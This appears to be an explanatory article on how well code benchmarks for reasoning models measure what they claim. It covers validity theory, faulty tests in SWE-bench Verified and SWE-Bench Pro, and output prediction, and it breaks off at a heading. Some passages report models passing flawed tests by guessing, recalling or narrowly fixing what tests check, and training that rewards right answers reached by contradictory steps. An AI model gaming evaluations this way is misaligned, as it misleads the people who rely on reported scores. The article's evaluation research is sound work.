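# Construct, internal and external validity in evaluating reasoning models on code tasks

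## What do construct, internal and external validity mean for a code benchmark?

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, and readers usually take a model's score as a sign of something broader than performance on those tasks, such as an understanding of programs or the ability to take over part of a developer's job. Validity is how well the evidence supports that inference. The concept came to software engineering from psychological testing and experiments on teaching, and it covers several ways a correctly calculated score can lead to a wrong conclusion.

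### Reasoning models and the tasks that test them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Examples from 2025 are OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Some companies keep the trace private. For that reason, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out OpenAI's models and studied five open ones in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*.

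Researchers test these models on code in three main ways. One is output prediction, in which the model receives a program and an input and must predict what the program returns, without running it. If the program doubles every number above 1 in a list and drops the rest, the right answer for [1, 2, 3] is [4, 6]. CRUXEval, a set of short Python functions, is a well-known benchmark of this kind.

In function writing, the model must write code from a description. One task in CoderEval, the benchmark that Halim and colleagues used, is to write a function that converts a readable file size to bytes, so that "500K" becomes 512,000.

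Repository repair is the largest of the three. The model receives a whole software project and a report of a fault, such as a date parser that crashes on an empty string, and must edit the project's files to fix it. SWE-bench takes such tasks from real GitHub issues. The reference patch is the change a human developer originally made to fix the fault.

Output prediction is scored by comparing the model's answer with the true value. The other two kinds of task need hidden tests, which are programs that check a submitted solution without being shown to the model. A hidden test for the file-size task would call the new function with "500K" and check that it returns 512,000. Repository benchmarks use fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place, and pass-to-pass tests, which check that the rest of the project still works. Some benchmarks show tests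 to the model. *RACE-Bench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 528 requests for new features, includes the fail-to-pass tests in the task description, so its task differs from one where the model sees only the request.

A model's pass rate, also called pass@1, is the share of tasks it solves with one attempt at each. This rate can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its code and collects its answer. When Liu and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model in three harnesses, the share of solved tasks ranged from 29% to 70%.

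### Where the terms come from

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed an idea from a committee of the American Psychological Association. Some tests are fairly easy to check. An employer who wants to predict job performance can compare test scores with later performance, and a spelling test can draw its words from a known list. A test of an attribute such as anxiety is harder to check because nobody has a fully adequate outside measure to compare it with. Cronbach and Meehl called such a postulated attribute a construct.

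Their main example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation if X is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. X might instead measure academic ambition, with ambitious students sweating when they fail. The tester then finds that X correlates at .45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the anxiety explanation. X hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

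A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score measures the ability it is said to measure. "Reasoning about code" is one such ability, or construct. A pass rate on output prediction describes performance on a set of tasks, and it becomes evidence about reasoning only once researchers have addressed rival explanations, such as the model having seen the same functions in training.

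The other two terms come from research on experiments. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), by Campbell and Stanley, distinguished them. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings and measures the effect extends to. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the "basic minimum" for interpreting an experiment, and held that nobody can completely settle the question of external validity. They also warned that increasing one often reduces the other. For example, a benchmark of ten-line functions lets researchers change one thing at a time, but its results are weak evidence of how a model would perform on a million-line project.

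Internal validity is the degree to which a difference in benchmark scores is due to the claimed cause. External validity is the degree to which a benchmark result holds for other tasks, languages, models and settings.

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe how the two traditions met. In 1979 Cook and Campbell brought construct validity into the theory of experiments and added a fourth type, statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the presumed cause and effect vary together. The 2002 book also states that validity is a property of inferences, not methods. It introduces the subject with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. The taps were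 often correct, but observers drew the wrong conclusion from them. Similarly, a good score on CRUXEval may support the claim that a model predicts the output of short Python functions without supporting the claim that it understands software.

Reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, is separate from validity. A reliable score can still support a bad inference, since a model that has memorised the answers will produce them on every run. But every inference needs some reliability, because there is no effect to explain if a difference in scores disappears on the second run. For benchmarks, reliability includes much of what Cook and Campbell called statistical conclusion validity.

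Software engineers adopted this vocabulary for their own experiments but never quite settled how to use it. *Validity threats in empirical software engineering research* (2010) called for common terminology. *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering* (Siegmund, Siegmund and Apel, 2015) still found no consensus on how to apply empirical methods properly. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023) offers a useful definition for benchmarks, dividing construct validity into how adequately the concept is defined and how well the indicators represent it. A benchmark can therefore fail because its designers define reasoning vaguely, or because they define it clearly but choose tasks that don't represent it.

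### One claim, from ability to conclusion

Suppose a paper reports that model A reasons about code better than model B. The researchers had to choose an ability to measure, select tasks that represent it, write a prompt, run the models, count the correct answers and draw a conclusion. An error at any of these steps can make the claim false even if the arithmetic is correct.

A benchmark may not define the ability it is meant to measure. Following a program line by line and planning a change across several files are different skills. If a paper doesn't specify which one it means, it may report a single winner even though each model is better at one of the two.

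A model may pass a task without having the ability the task is meant to measure. One cause is contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or solutions in a model's training data, which allows the model to recall an answer it was meant to work out. Researchers test for such shortcuts with semantics-preserving rewrites, which change a program's text but not its behaviour, for example by renaming variables. A model that has the ability can also fail a task if a faulty test rejects its correct solution.

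Researchers also usually pick one wording of the prompt, and a different wording might have favoured the other model. Halim and colleagues tested a related case, in which the second prompt added information about the surrounding code rather than just rewording the instruction. With the original prompt, Qwen3-14B solved 30.87% of 230 tasks and QwQ-32B solved 27.83%. With the fuller prompt, QwQ-32B led by 30.43% to 30.00%, a difference of one task. The first result alone would have suggested that Qwen3-14B was better, but given both results, it is sensible to conclude that the experiment cannot rank the two models.

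The harness used during the run may determine which model scores higher. Liu and colleagues tested several models in each harness on a 100-task subset of their benchmark. In AutoCodeRover, which uses the code's syntax to guide the model through a project, OpenAI's GPT solved 37% of tasks and the Chinese model GLM solved 19%. In mini-SWE-Agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, GPT solved 71% and GLM 79%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain GLM's eight-point lead in mini-SWE-Agent, but it is much less likely to explain GPT's eighteen-point lead in AutoCodeRover. A claim that GPT is the better programmer would therefore depend on the choice of harness.

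The score itself may also be too coarse for the comparison. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Of the 14 hard tasks, the model solved three at low effort, five at medium and four at high (21%, 36% and 29%). Of the other 86 tasks, it solved 43, 49 and 48. Xue and colleagues conclude that effort has little influence on correctness. The counts are compatible with that conclusion, but they are too small to exclude a useful gain from more effort.

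Finally, the conclusion tends to be broader than everything before it. "Code" in the claim covers languages that nobody tested. "Model A" may by then refer to a newer version than the one tested. The models in the study by Xue and colleagues, for example, date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

### The same threat under different headings

Software engineering papers usually discuss such weaknesses near the end, in a section called "threats to validity". The section customarily has a paragraph for each type of validity, in which the authors name a weakness and describe what they did to reduce it. Papers vary a good deal in what they put under each type, and human labelling is the clearest example.

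Halim and colleagues had two annotators read 1,150 reasoning traces and mark what the model was doing in each part, such as recalling knowledge or writing a test. They list the risks of manual annotation and the randomness of the models' output under internal validity, and the restriction to Python under external validity. They have no heading for construct validity, under which one could well ask whether their 15 categories capture how a model reasons.

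Xue and colleagues asked 21 graduate students to rate traces for efficiency, logical consistency and completeness. They discuss the students' background under internal validity, along with the concern that these three dimensions may miss part of what makes reasoning good. By Cronbach and Meehl's account, that concern is about construct validity. Xue and colleagues do discuss the subjectivity of "reasoning quality" under construct validity, and they add a separate heading, temporal validity, for the speed at which new models arrive.

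Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge reasoning steps, and they list its possible bias under internal validity. Their paper, too, has no heading for construct validity. They question whether the tests cover the whole feature request, which is a construct problem, and discuss this at length in a different part of the paper.

The disagreement has some logic. Campbell and Stanley list changes in the observers or scorers as a threat to internal validity, so an author who follows that list will put labelling there. An author who starts from Cronbach and Meehl will ask what the label stands for, which is a question of construct validity. Whether students judge a trace as working developers would is a question of external validity in Campbell and Stanley's terms, because it is about carrying a result to another population.

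The sorting used in the sections below goes by the inference that a problem damages. This follows from the point in Shadish and colleagues that validity belongs to inferences and that one choice of method can affect several types of validity at once. Under this rule "human labelling" has no single place:

| Problem with the labels | Inference it damages | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators label the same trace differently | A second round of labelling would give the same result | Reliability |
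| The categories leave out part of what good reasoning involves | The score measures the quality of reasoning | Construct validity |
| Annotators know which model wrote a trace and favour it | The difference in scores comes from the models | Internal validity |
| All the annotators are students | Working developers would judge the same way | External validity |

The rule matters in practice because the remedies differ. Double annotation, in which two people label the same items without seeing each other's labels, addresses the problem in the first row. Researchers then usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators and corrects for chance agreement. A high kappa doesn't address the problem in the second row, because two people can agree perfectly while applying categories that don't capture what the researchers meant to measure.

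### How often benchmark authors argue for validity

A threats section depends on the authors' candour, so it helps to know what benchmark papers usually do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of this kind among the works discussed here. It started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

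For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon the authors wanted to measure, the task, the scoring metric and the claims. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement had a mean kappa of .524 (a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa).

Of the 445 papers, 53.4% presented evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. For more specific support, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others on similar phenomena, and 32.4% included a human baseline. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned phenomena whose meaning is disputed.

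Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, readers cannot directly tell a real lead from a gap of one or two tasks like those above.

A further 21.1% used structured response formats such as JSON, a strict notation for data, for at least some of their tasks, and 8.6% used nothing else. These formats make automatic scoring convenient, but they also test formatting, because a model can work out the right value and still lose the point by misplacing a bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that formatting errors can be distinguished from wrong answers.

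Bean and colleagues illustrate a defensible claim with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that many papers have used to test reasoning. They judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, with contamination as a likely reason for part of the rise in scores. They are less satisfied when authors generalize the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Treating success at predicting the output of short functions as evidence of "reasoning about code" is a similar generalization.

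These percentages describe language-model benchmarks in general. About 25 of the papers (5.7%) cover code generation, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also ends in 2024, before most of the work on reasoning models. The review is therefore good evidence of common practice across the field but weak evidence about any particular code benchmark.

### Putting a number on construct validity

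Counting the papers that argue for validity does not show how good the arguments are. Kearns (2025), the review's second author, tried to measure that directly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026. The thesis turns Cronbach and Meehl's pattern of correlations into a statistical model. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity.

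The simplest formal version is the latent factor model that psychologists use for human abilities:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on several benchmarks, and f is the list of its levels on a smaller number of abilities that nobody can observe directly. L is a table of weights, called loadings, for how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is error. Researchers know x for many models and estimate the rest. If benchmarks a and b should measure ability c and benchmark d should not, then the loadings of a and b on c should both be positive and larger than d's loading on c.

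Language models fit this scheme less well than people do, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac (2024) fitted such a factor model to scores from 591 language models and found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Kearns, who reviews these results, argues that such factors are often stand-ins for model size. The evidence for that is mixed, because size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data.

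Kearns also describes work by the computer scientists Ruan and colleagues (2024), who compress a model's benchmark scores into a few capability values, relate those values to the computing power used in training, and use them to predict scores on new tasks. Their method does not account for measurement error in the observed scores.

Kearns combines the two approaches in the structured capabilities model. In it, a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores, with some error in the scores. Kearns fitted all three models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for open language models. The structured capabilities model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' method.

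Applying this to reasoning models on code would not be straightforward. The scores in the thesis come from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied language and logic tasks, and the thesis's model requires the size of each language model. Companies often keep sizes secret, so Xue and colleagues could list one for only two of their six reasoning models.

Averaging over many benchmarks reduces only the errors they do not share. This limits Kearns's argument that many flawed benchmarks together can still give a sound estimate because their individual errors should average out. If a model's training data contain most of the public code benchmarks, its scores on all of them will rise together, and the correlations produced by this contamination would look like convergent validity.

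## Does passing the tests show that the task was solved?

A pass rate on function writing or repository repair is the share of submissions that pass a set of tests, but readers usually take it as the share of tasks solved. The two shares differ when the tests reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. On the best-known repair benchmarks, both errors are common enough to move a model's score by several points, and sometimes by more than ten.

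### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

On GitHub, a website where developers keep and discuss code, an issue is a written report of a fault or a request for a change. Developers propose fixes in pull requests, which typically contain the changed code and some new tests. SWE-bench (2023) uses issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The issue becomes the task description, and the pull request supplies the reference patch and the new tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a task counts as solved only if the submission passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test.

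The method gives benchmark designers an existing problem, answer and set of tests, but developers wrote all three for other purposes. An issue often starts a long discussion about what the project needs, and the model gets only the first message. Developers wrote the tests with one particular fix in mind, so the tests may depend on that fix's function names or error messages.

OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 that had no major problems. It released them that August with the post *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, and companies were soon quoting SWE-bench Verified scores when they announced new models.

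### What test errors do to a score

Let s be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, r the share of its right solutions that the tests reject, and a the share of its wrong solutions that the tests accept. Then:

observed pass rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

Here s(1 − r) is the share of tasks with correct solutions that pass, and (1 − s)a is the share with wrong solutions that pass. If r is 0.10 and a is 0.20, a model that truly solves 70% of the tasks has an observed pass rate of 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69%. A model that truly solves 50% has an observed pass rate of 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 55%. The observed gap is therefore 14 points, although the real gap is 20.

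The formula can also be written as a + s(1 − r − a), so the gap between any two models' scores is the gap between their true rates multiplied by the same factor, 0.7 in this example. A perfect model would score 90%, and a model that solved nothing would score 20%. At a true rate of two-thirds, the errors cancel out and the score equals the true rate, even though the tests give the wrong result for many individual solutions.

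*CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, reports this kind of cancellation. After an audit of the tests, regrading 1,890 stored programs for 135 tasks changed the verdict for 170 of them (9.0%). Because 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, the total number of passing programs rose by only four.

Ranking models by test score gives the correct order if r and a are the same for every model, but may not if they differ. Suppose the tests reject 10% of each model's correct solutions (r = 0.10). One model solves 60% of the tasks, and the tests accept 30% of its wrong solutions. The other solves 65%, and the tests accept 10% of its wrong solutions. The weaker model then scores 66% and the stronger one 62%. This could happen if the weaker model tends to fix only the case described in the issue, since that is often the case the tests check.

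### Correct fixes that fail

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

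In results published in February 2026, OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks (about 82) to have serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the developer's implementation (OpenAI called these "narrow" tests). In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour missing from the description ("wide" tests). Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

One of the narrow cases comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the test file imports the function by name. A model could add the type hints correctly, call its helper something else, and fail with an import error before any test ran.

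OpenAI's example of wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Somebody reported that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic missed zero as a solution, and the developer fixed that fault and two others in a single pull request. The task description contains only that report, but the tests cover all three faults. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault but failed on the other two.

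If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, and there may be more among the 362 that nobody checked. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because tests that reject correct solutions cause failures and so are overrepresented in an audit of frequently failed tasks. The audit also misses tasks whose tests accept almost anything, because o3 passes them every time.

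In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) avoided this problem by reading all 500 tasks in the benchmark. They found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68 of them (13.6%). They then compared this result with the records of 131 agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard (an agent is a model working in a harness that lets it act on its own). Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 41.2% had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Extrapolating from the 34 unsolved tasks alone would have given an estimate of about 206 mismatched tasks in the benchmark, three times the actual number.

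Wang and colleagues read more tasks than OpenAI but found fewer faults, mainly because they counted different things as faults. They treated an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for missing information or if later discussion had changed what was wanted. They found only one task whose tests required exact wording that the issue didn't give. In their largest group, 30 tasks, the reference patch was defective and needed a later correction. Tests written for such a patch may require the wrong behaviour.

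When Wang and colleagues removed the 68 tasks, the agents' pass rates rose by 2.77 percentage points on average, and 84 of the 131 agents changed rank. Most moved only one or two places, but nine of the top ten positions changed. Leaderboard positions near the top therefore mean little, although correcting this fault probably wouldn't reverse the order of two agents ten places apart.

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

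In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, citing the faulty tests and signs that models had seen the tasks in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* describes longer tasks that require edits across several files. The 731 public tasks cover Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Scale AI again took the tasks from the history of real projects, but added a list of requirements to each description to tell models what the tests expected.

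OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports an audit in which an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

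In one broken task, the model must write table-of-contents entries as text. The examples in the description begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

Other tasks were broken because their tests checked too little of the requested feature. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

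Models can pass broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

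OpenAI's engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so their work is weak evidence about the 445 that the filter passed over. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI made its February recommendation, used Anthropic's Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault in the tests was leniency. For example, one task was to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another task, only a wrong solution could pass the tests, because the original developer had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The random sample makes this better evidence about the whole benchmark than an audit of flagged tasks, but the verdicts come mostly from one language model.

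At least four other groups have since reviewed the same 731 tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, removed only tasks with specific public evidence of a fault. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected edition whose developers collected publicly reported problems and revised most of the affected tasks, usually because the tests were too narrow. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100 and set the threshold at 80. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the most thorough revision, repaired or discarded about two-thirds of the tasks, leaving 642 in total.

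| Audit | What counted as a fault | Tasks out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Released evidence about that task | 113 |
| SWE-Bench Pro Verified | A publicly reported problem | 119 |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | A serious fault in a flagged task | 200 |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | A serious fault in a flagged task | 249 |
| *SWEPatchTest* | A test-quality score below 80 | 270 |
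| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | A need for repair or removal | 480 |

These counts are compatible, since a task can need repair and still be useful. But a claim that some percentage of a benchmark is broken means little unless readers know what counted as broken.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Tests that are too lenient are harder to notice, because people rarely investigate solutions that pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such tests by writing stronger ones for SWE-bench Verified and regrading solutions that had passed the original tests.

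OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the tests. It first used the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests to write new tests that covered more cases. A program then identified patch-related lines of code that no test had run, and GPT-5 added tests to reach them. Next, the model wrote deliberately wrong fixes that still passed the tests supplied with the task. Whenever one of these fixes also passed the new tests, GPT-5 wrote another test to catch it. This last step is a form of mutation testing, an older technique in which programmers plant faults in code to see whether the tests detect them.

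Yu and colleagues then ran the stronger tests on the 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents that the original tests had accepted, and 2,184 of them (19.78%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and the average drop was 14.56 points. Yu and colleagues report that UTBoost, an earlier tool that also uses a language model to add tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so finding few wrong solutions is weak evidence that few exist.

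In the formula, *a* is the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. It is considerably larger than the 19.78%, which is the share of accepted patches that are wrong. If the stronger tests are right and the original tests rejected no correct solutions, the top agent failed to solve 37.8% of the tasks. The original tests still accepted its wrong patches on 16.6% of all tasks, so *a* is about 0.44 (16.6/37.8). At that value, a real gap of 20 points between two models would appear as about 11.

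Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the average drop was 16.46 points. The new tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 64.7% of these tasks, compared with 50.2% in SWE-Bench Verified. This comparison is slightly unfair to Pro because its sample included only tasks that some agent had passed, while the Verified figure covers all 500 tasks, including those with no accepted patch to reject.

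### Can stronger tests be too strict?

GPT-5 saw the reference patch when it wrote the new tests, so it could easily have written tests that only that patch would pass. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues had the model look for and rewrite tests that depended on exact error messages or on an order that the issue didn't require. They also checked the tests against alternative fixes that a majority of three language-model judgements had classed as equivalent to the reference patch. If a test rejected one of these fixes, the model loosened the test.

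Some overly strict tests still got through. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53 of them, and corrected these before calculating the main results. They also report results without strengthened tests for those 53 tasks. In that case, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches instead of 2,184, so nearly a quarter of the rejections depend on the researchers' own repairs. The average drop is still large, at 11.22 points.

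The remaining uncertainty is about which patches count as wrong. In the paper's main example, the task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. In 25 accepted patches, the agents left out this conversion, so a password stored as a number causes an error. The original tests used only a text password. A careful developer might well include the conversion, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. One could therefore consider these patches incomplete or the new test too broad.

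Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by incomplete fixes. Every category was a kind of error, so the exercise doesn't estimate how many of the 100 were correct. It would help if outside developers judged a random sample of rejected patches, with "correct" as a possible verdict. Until then, 62.2% is best read as the top agent's score under a stricter standard. The true rate could be higher, particularly since the original tests also rejected some correct fixes.

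### Tools for finding broken tasks

The cheapest check is to run each reference patch against its own tests. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) did this for a new benchmark of 113 tasks in under an hour for less than a dollar. Every task failed on the first run because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim installed it, four reference patches still failed, and failed again when run alone. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests unstable or the environment out of date.

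*Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of this check. It builds a task by taking an old pull request and undoing its effect in the current version of the project. It keeps the task only if the relevant tests pass before the change is undone, fail afterwards, and pass again once the change is restored. This produced 900 tasks from 1,130 changes. Four coding agents solved 41.1% of the tasks in both the original and the rebuilt versions, but results for individual tasks agreed only 89.7% of the time. Each agent ran only once on each version, so some of the disagreement is probably chance.

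The pass-fail-pass check proves that the tests can detect whether the change is there, but not that they would accept a different correct solution or reject a partial one. The Pylint task would pass this check, since the reference patch contains `get_annotation` and the old code doesn't.

Finding that kind of fault requires comparing the description with the tests, and language models now do much of this work. Wang and colleagues built a tool in which several model-based agents compare the issue, the discussion and the code. They tested it on two other benchmarks with hand-labelled tasks. With the best model for each, it correctly classified 92.12% of the tasks in SWE-Gym and 91.67% in SWE-bench Multilingual. However, about 22% of the tasks it flagged in SWE-bench Multilingual were sound. A benchmark designer who deleted every flagged task would lose good ones, so flags are more useful as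 a list for people to check.

Human screening misses some kinds of defects too. Wang and colleagues found mismatches in 44.3% of tasks in SWE-Gym, which had not gone through the screening used for Verified. Tests that required unstated wording affected 15.9% of SWE-Gym tasks but only 0.2% of Verified. Defective reference patches were about equally common in both, at 6.2% and 6.0%. Reviewers can spot an unstated error message by reading the task, but a defect in the reference patch may become apparent only when developers correct it months later.

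*SWE-Bench Pro V2* combined two methods. In the first, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch without running anything, and a person reviewed the flags, which left 161 tasks. In the second, four combinations of model and harness attempted every task, and a language model decided whether the model or the task was to blame for each failure, which added 39 tasks. The second method examined only failures, so it could not detect tests that were too lenient, which is a good reason to combine it with the first.

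### What has replaced these benchmarks

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. *TestJack* (2026), an October paper on auditing coding benchmarks, still calls it the de facto standard, months after OpenAI stopped using it. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

Kim audited DeepSWE, a benchmark that the company Datacurve released in May 2026. It has 113 tasks from 91 projects in five languages, according to the research group Epoch AI. Datacurve had people write the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from old pull requests, and each task has tests written to check only the program's visible behavior. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* documentation, a solution can use any function names or structure, which should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint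 task. In the current version, 1.1, the tests run in a separate clean environment, so nothing the agent leaves on its machine can affect the grade.

The outside evidence on DeepSWE's tests is encouraging but limited. *SWEPatchTest* audited them and found that 110 of the 113 tasks met its standard, compared with 461 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. However, the audit relied on a language model's scores, and three of its four criteria concern strictness, relevance and basic function. It would not necessarily have caught tests that leave part of a feature unchecked.

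Datacurve's criticism of its rival should be read with more caution. Datacurve puts the error rates of SWE-Bench Pro's tests at 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If these are a and r in the formula, no model could score above 75%, yet OpenAI reports a score of 80.3%. Either the percentages were calculated on a different base or they don't hold for the newest models.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, and a solution that fails any compulsory criterion scores zero. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, partly because reviewers found faults in the original. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

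Cognition deliberately includes requirements that the task description leaves out. If the description reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, Cognition expects the agent to fix both. Under OpenAI's February definition, a test for the second bug would be faulty because it is a wide test. In its July audit, OpenAI was more lenient towards requirements that a model could work out from nearby code. The disagreement is about the construct, which could be how well a model follows a written request or whether a maintainer could rely on its work. Under the first construct, a patch that fixes only the reported bug is correct, and a test for the second bug wrongly rejects it. The same patch is wrong under the second construct, so a test suite that accepts it is too weak.

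## Does a right answer show that the model reasoned about the code?

Output prediction avoids the problem of faulty tests because it compares the model's answer with the program's true output. But a match doesn't prove that the model reasoned about the code, because a model can give the right output without working through the program.

### Why researchers use output prediction

Predicting a program's output seems to require tracing the code as programmers do by hand, following each branch and loop and keeping track of the variables. The model doesn't have to write any code, so the score doesn't mix tracing with writing. The standard benchmarks, CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, both date from 2024. CRUXEval has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, which Meta's Code Llama model generated. It also has a reverse task, input prediction, in which the model must find an input that produces a given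 output. LiveCodeBench takes its programs from contest sites such as LeetCode and uses about 480 of them for output prediction.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Meta that suggests how separate the skills of predicting what code does and fixing software issues can be. When Meta added records of running Python programs to a small model's training, the model's score on CRUXEval, which tests prediction, rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests issue fixing, stayed at about 18%.

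A model can get an output right without tracing the code. It may have seen the program and its output in training (see the next section). It may also rely on surface cues such as names. For example, the LiveCodeBench function `isAcronym` checks whether a string equals the joined first letters of a list of words. Given the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", a model could answer False from the function's name alone, since one letter can't be the acronym of two words. That is a reasonable inference, but the model would give the same answer if the code had a bug.

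Finally, the model may guess. Suppose a model can trace half of a set of true-or-false tasks and guesses the rest. It will get 75% right, and a third of its right answers will be guesses. If it can trace only a fifth of them, it will still get 60% right, but two-thirds of its right answers will be guesses.

Training can encourage such shortcuts. According to *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), which proposes a different training method, the usual approach gives full reward for a right final answer even if the earlier steps contradict what the program does.

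### Nine models and their explanations

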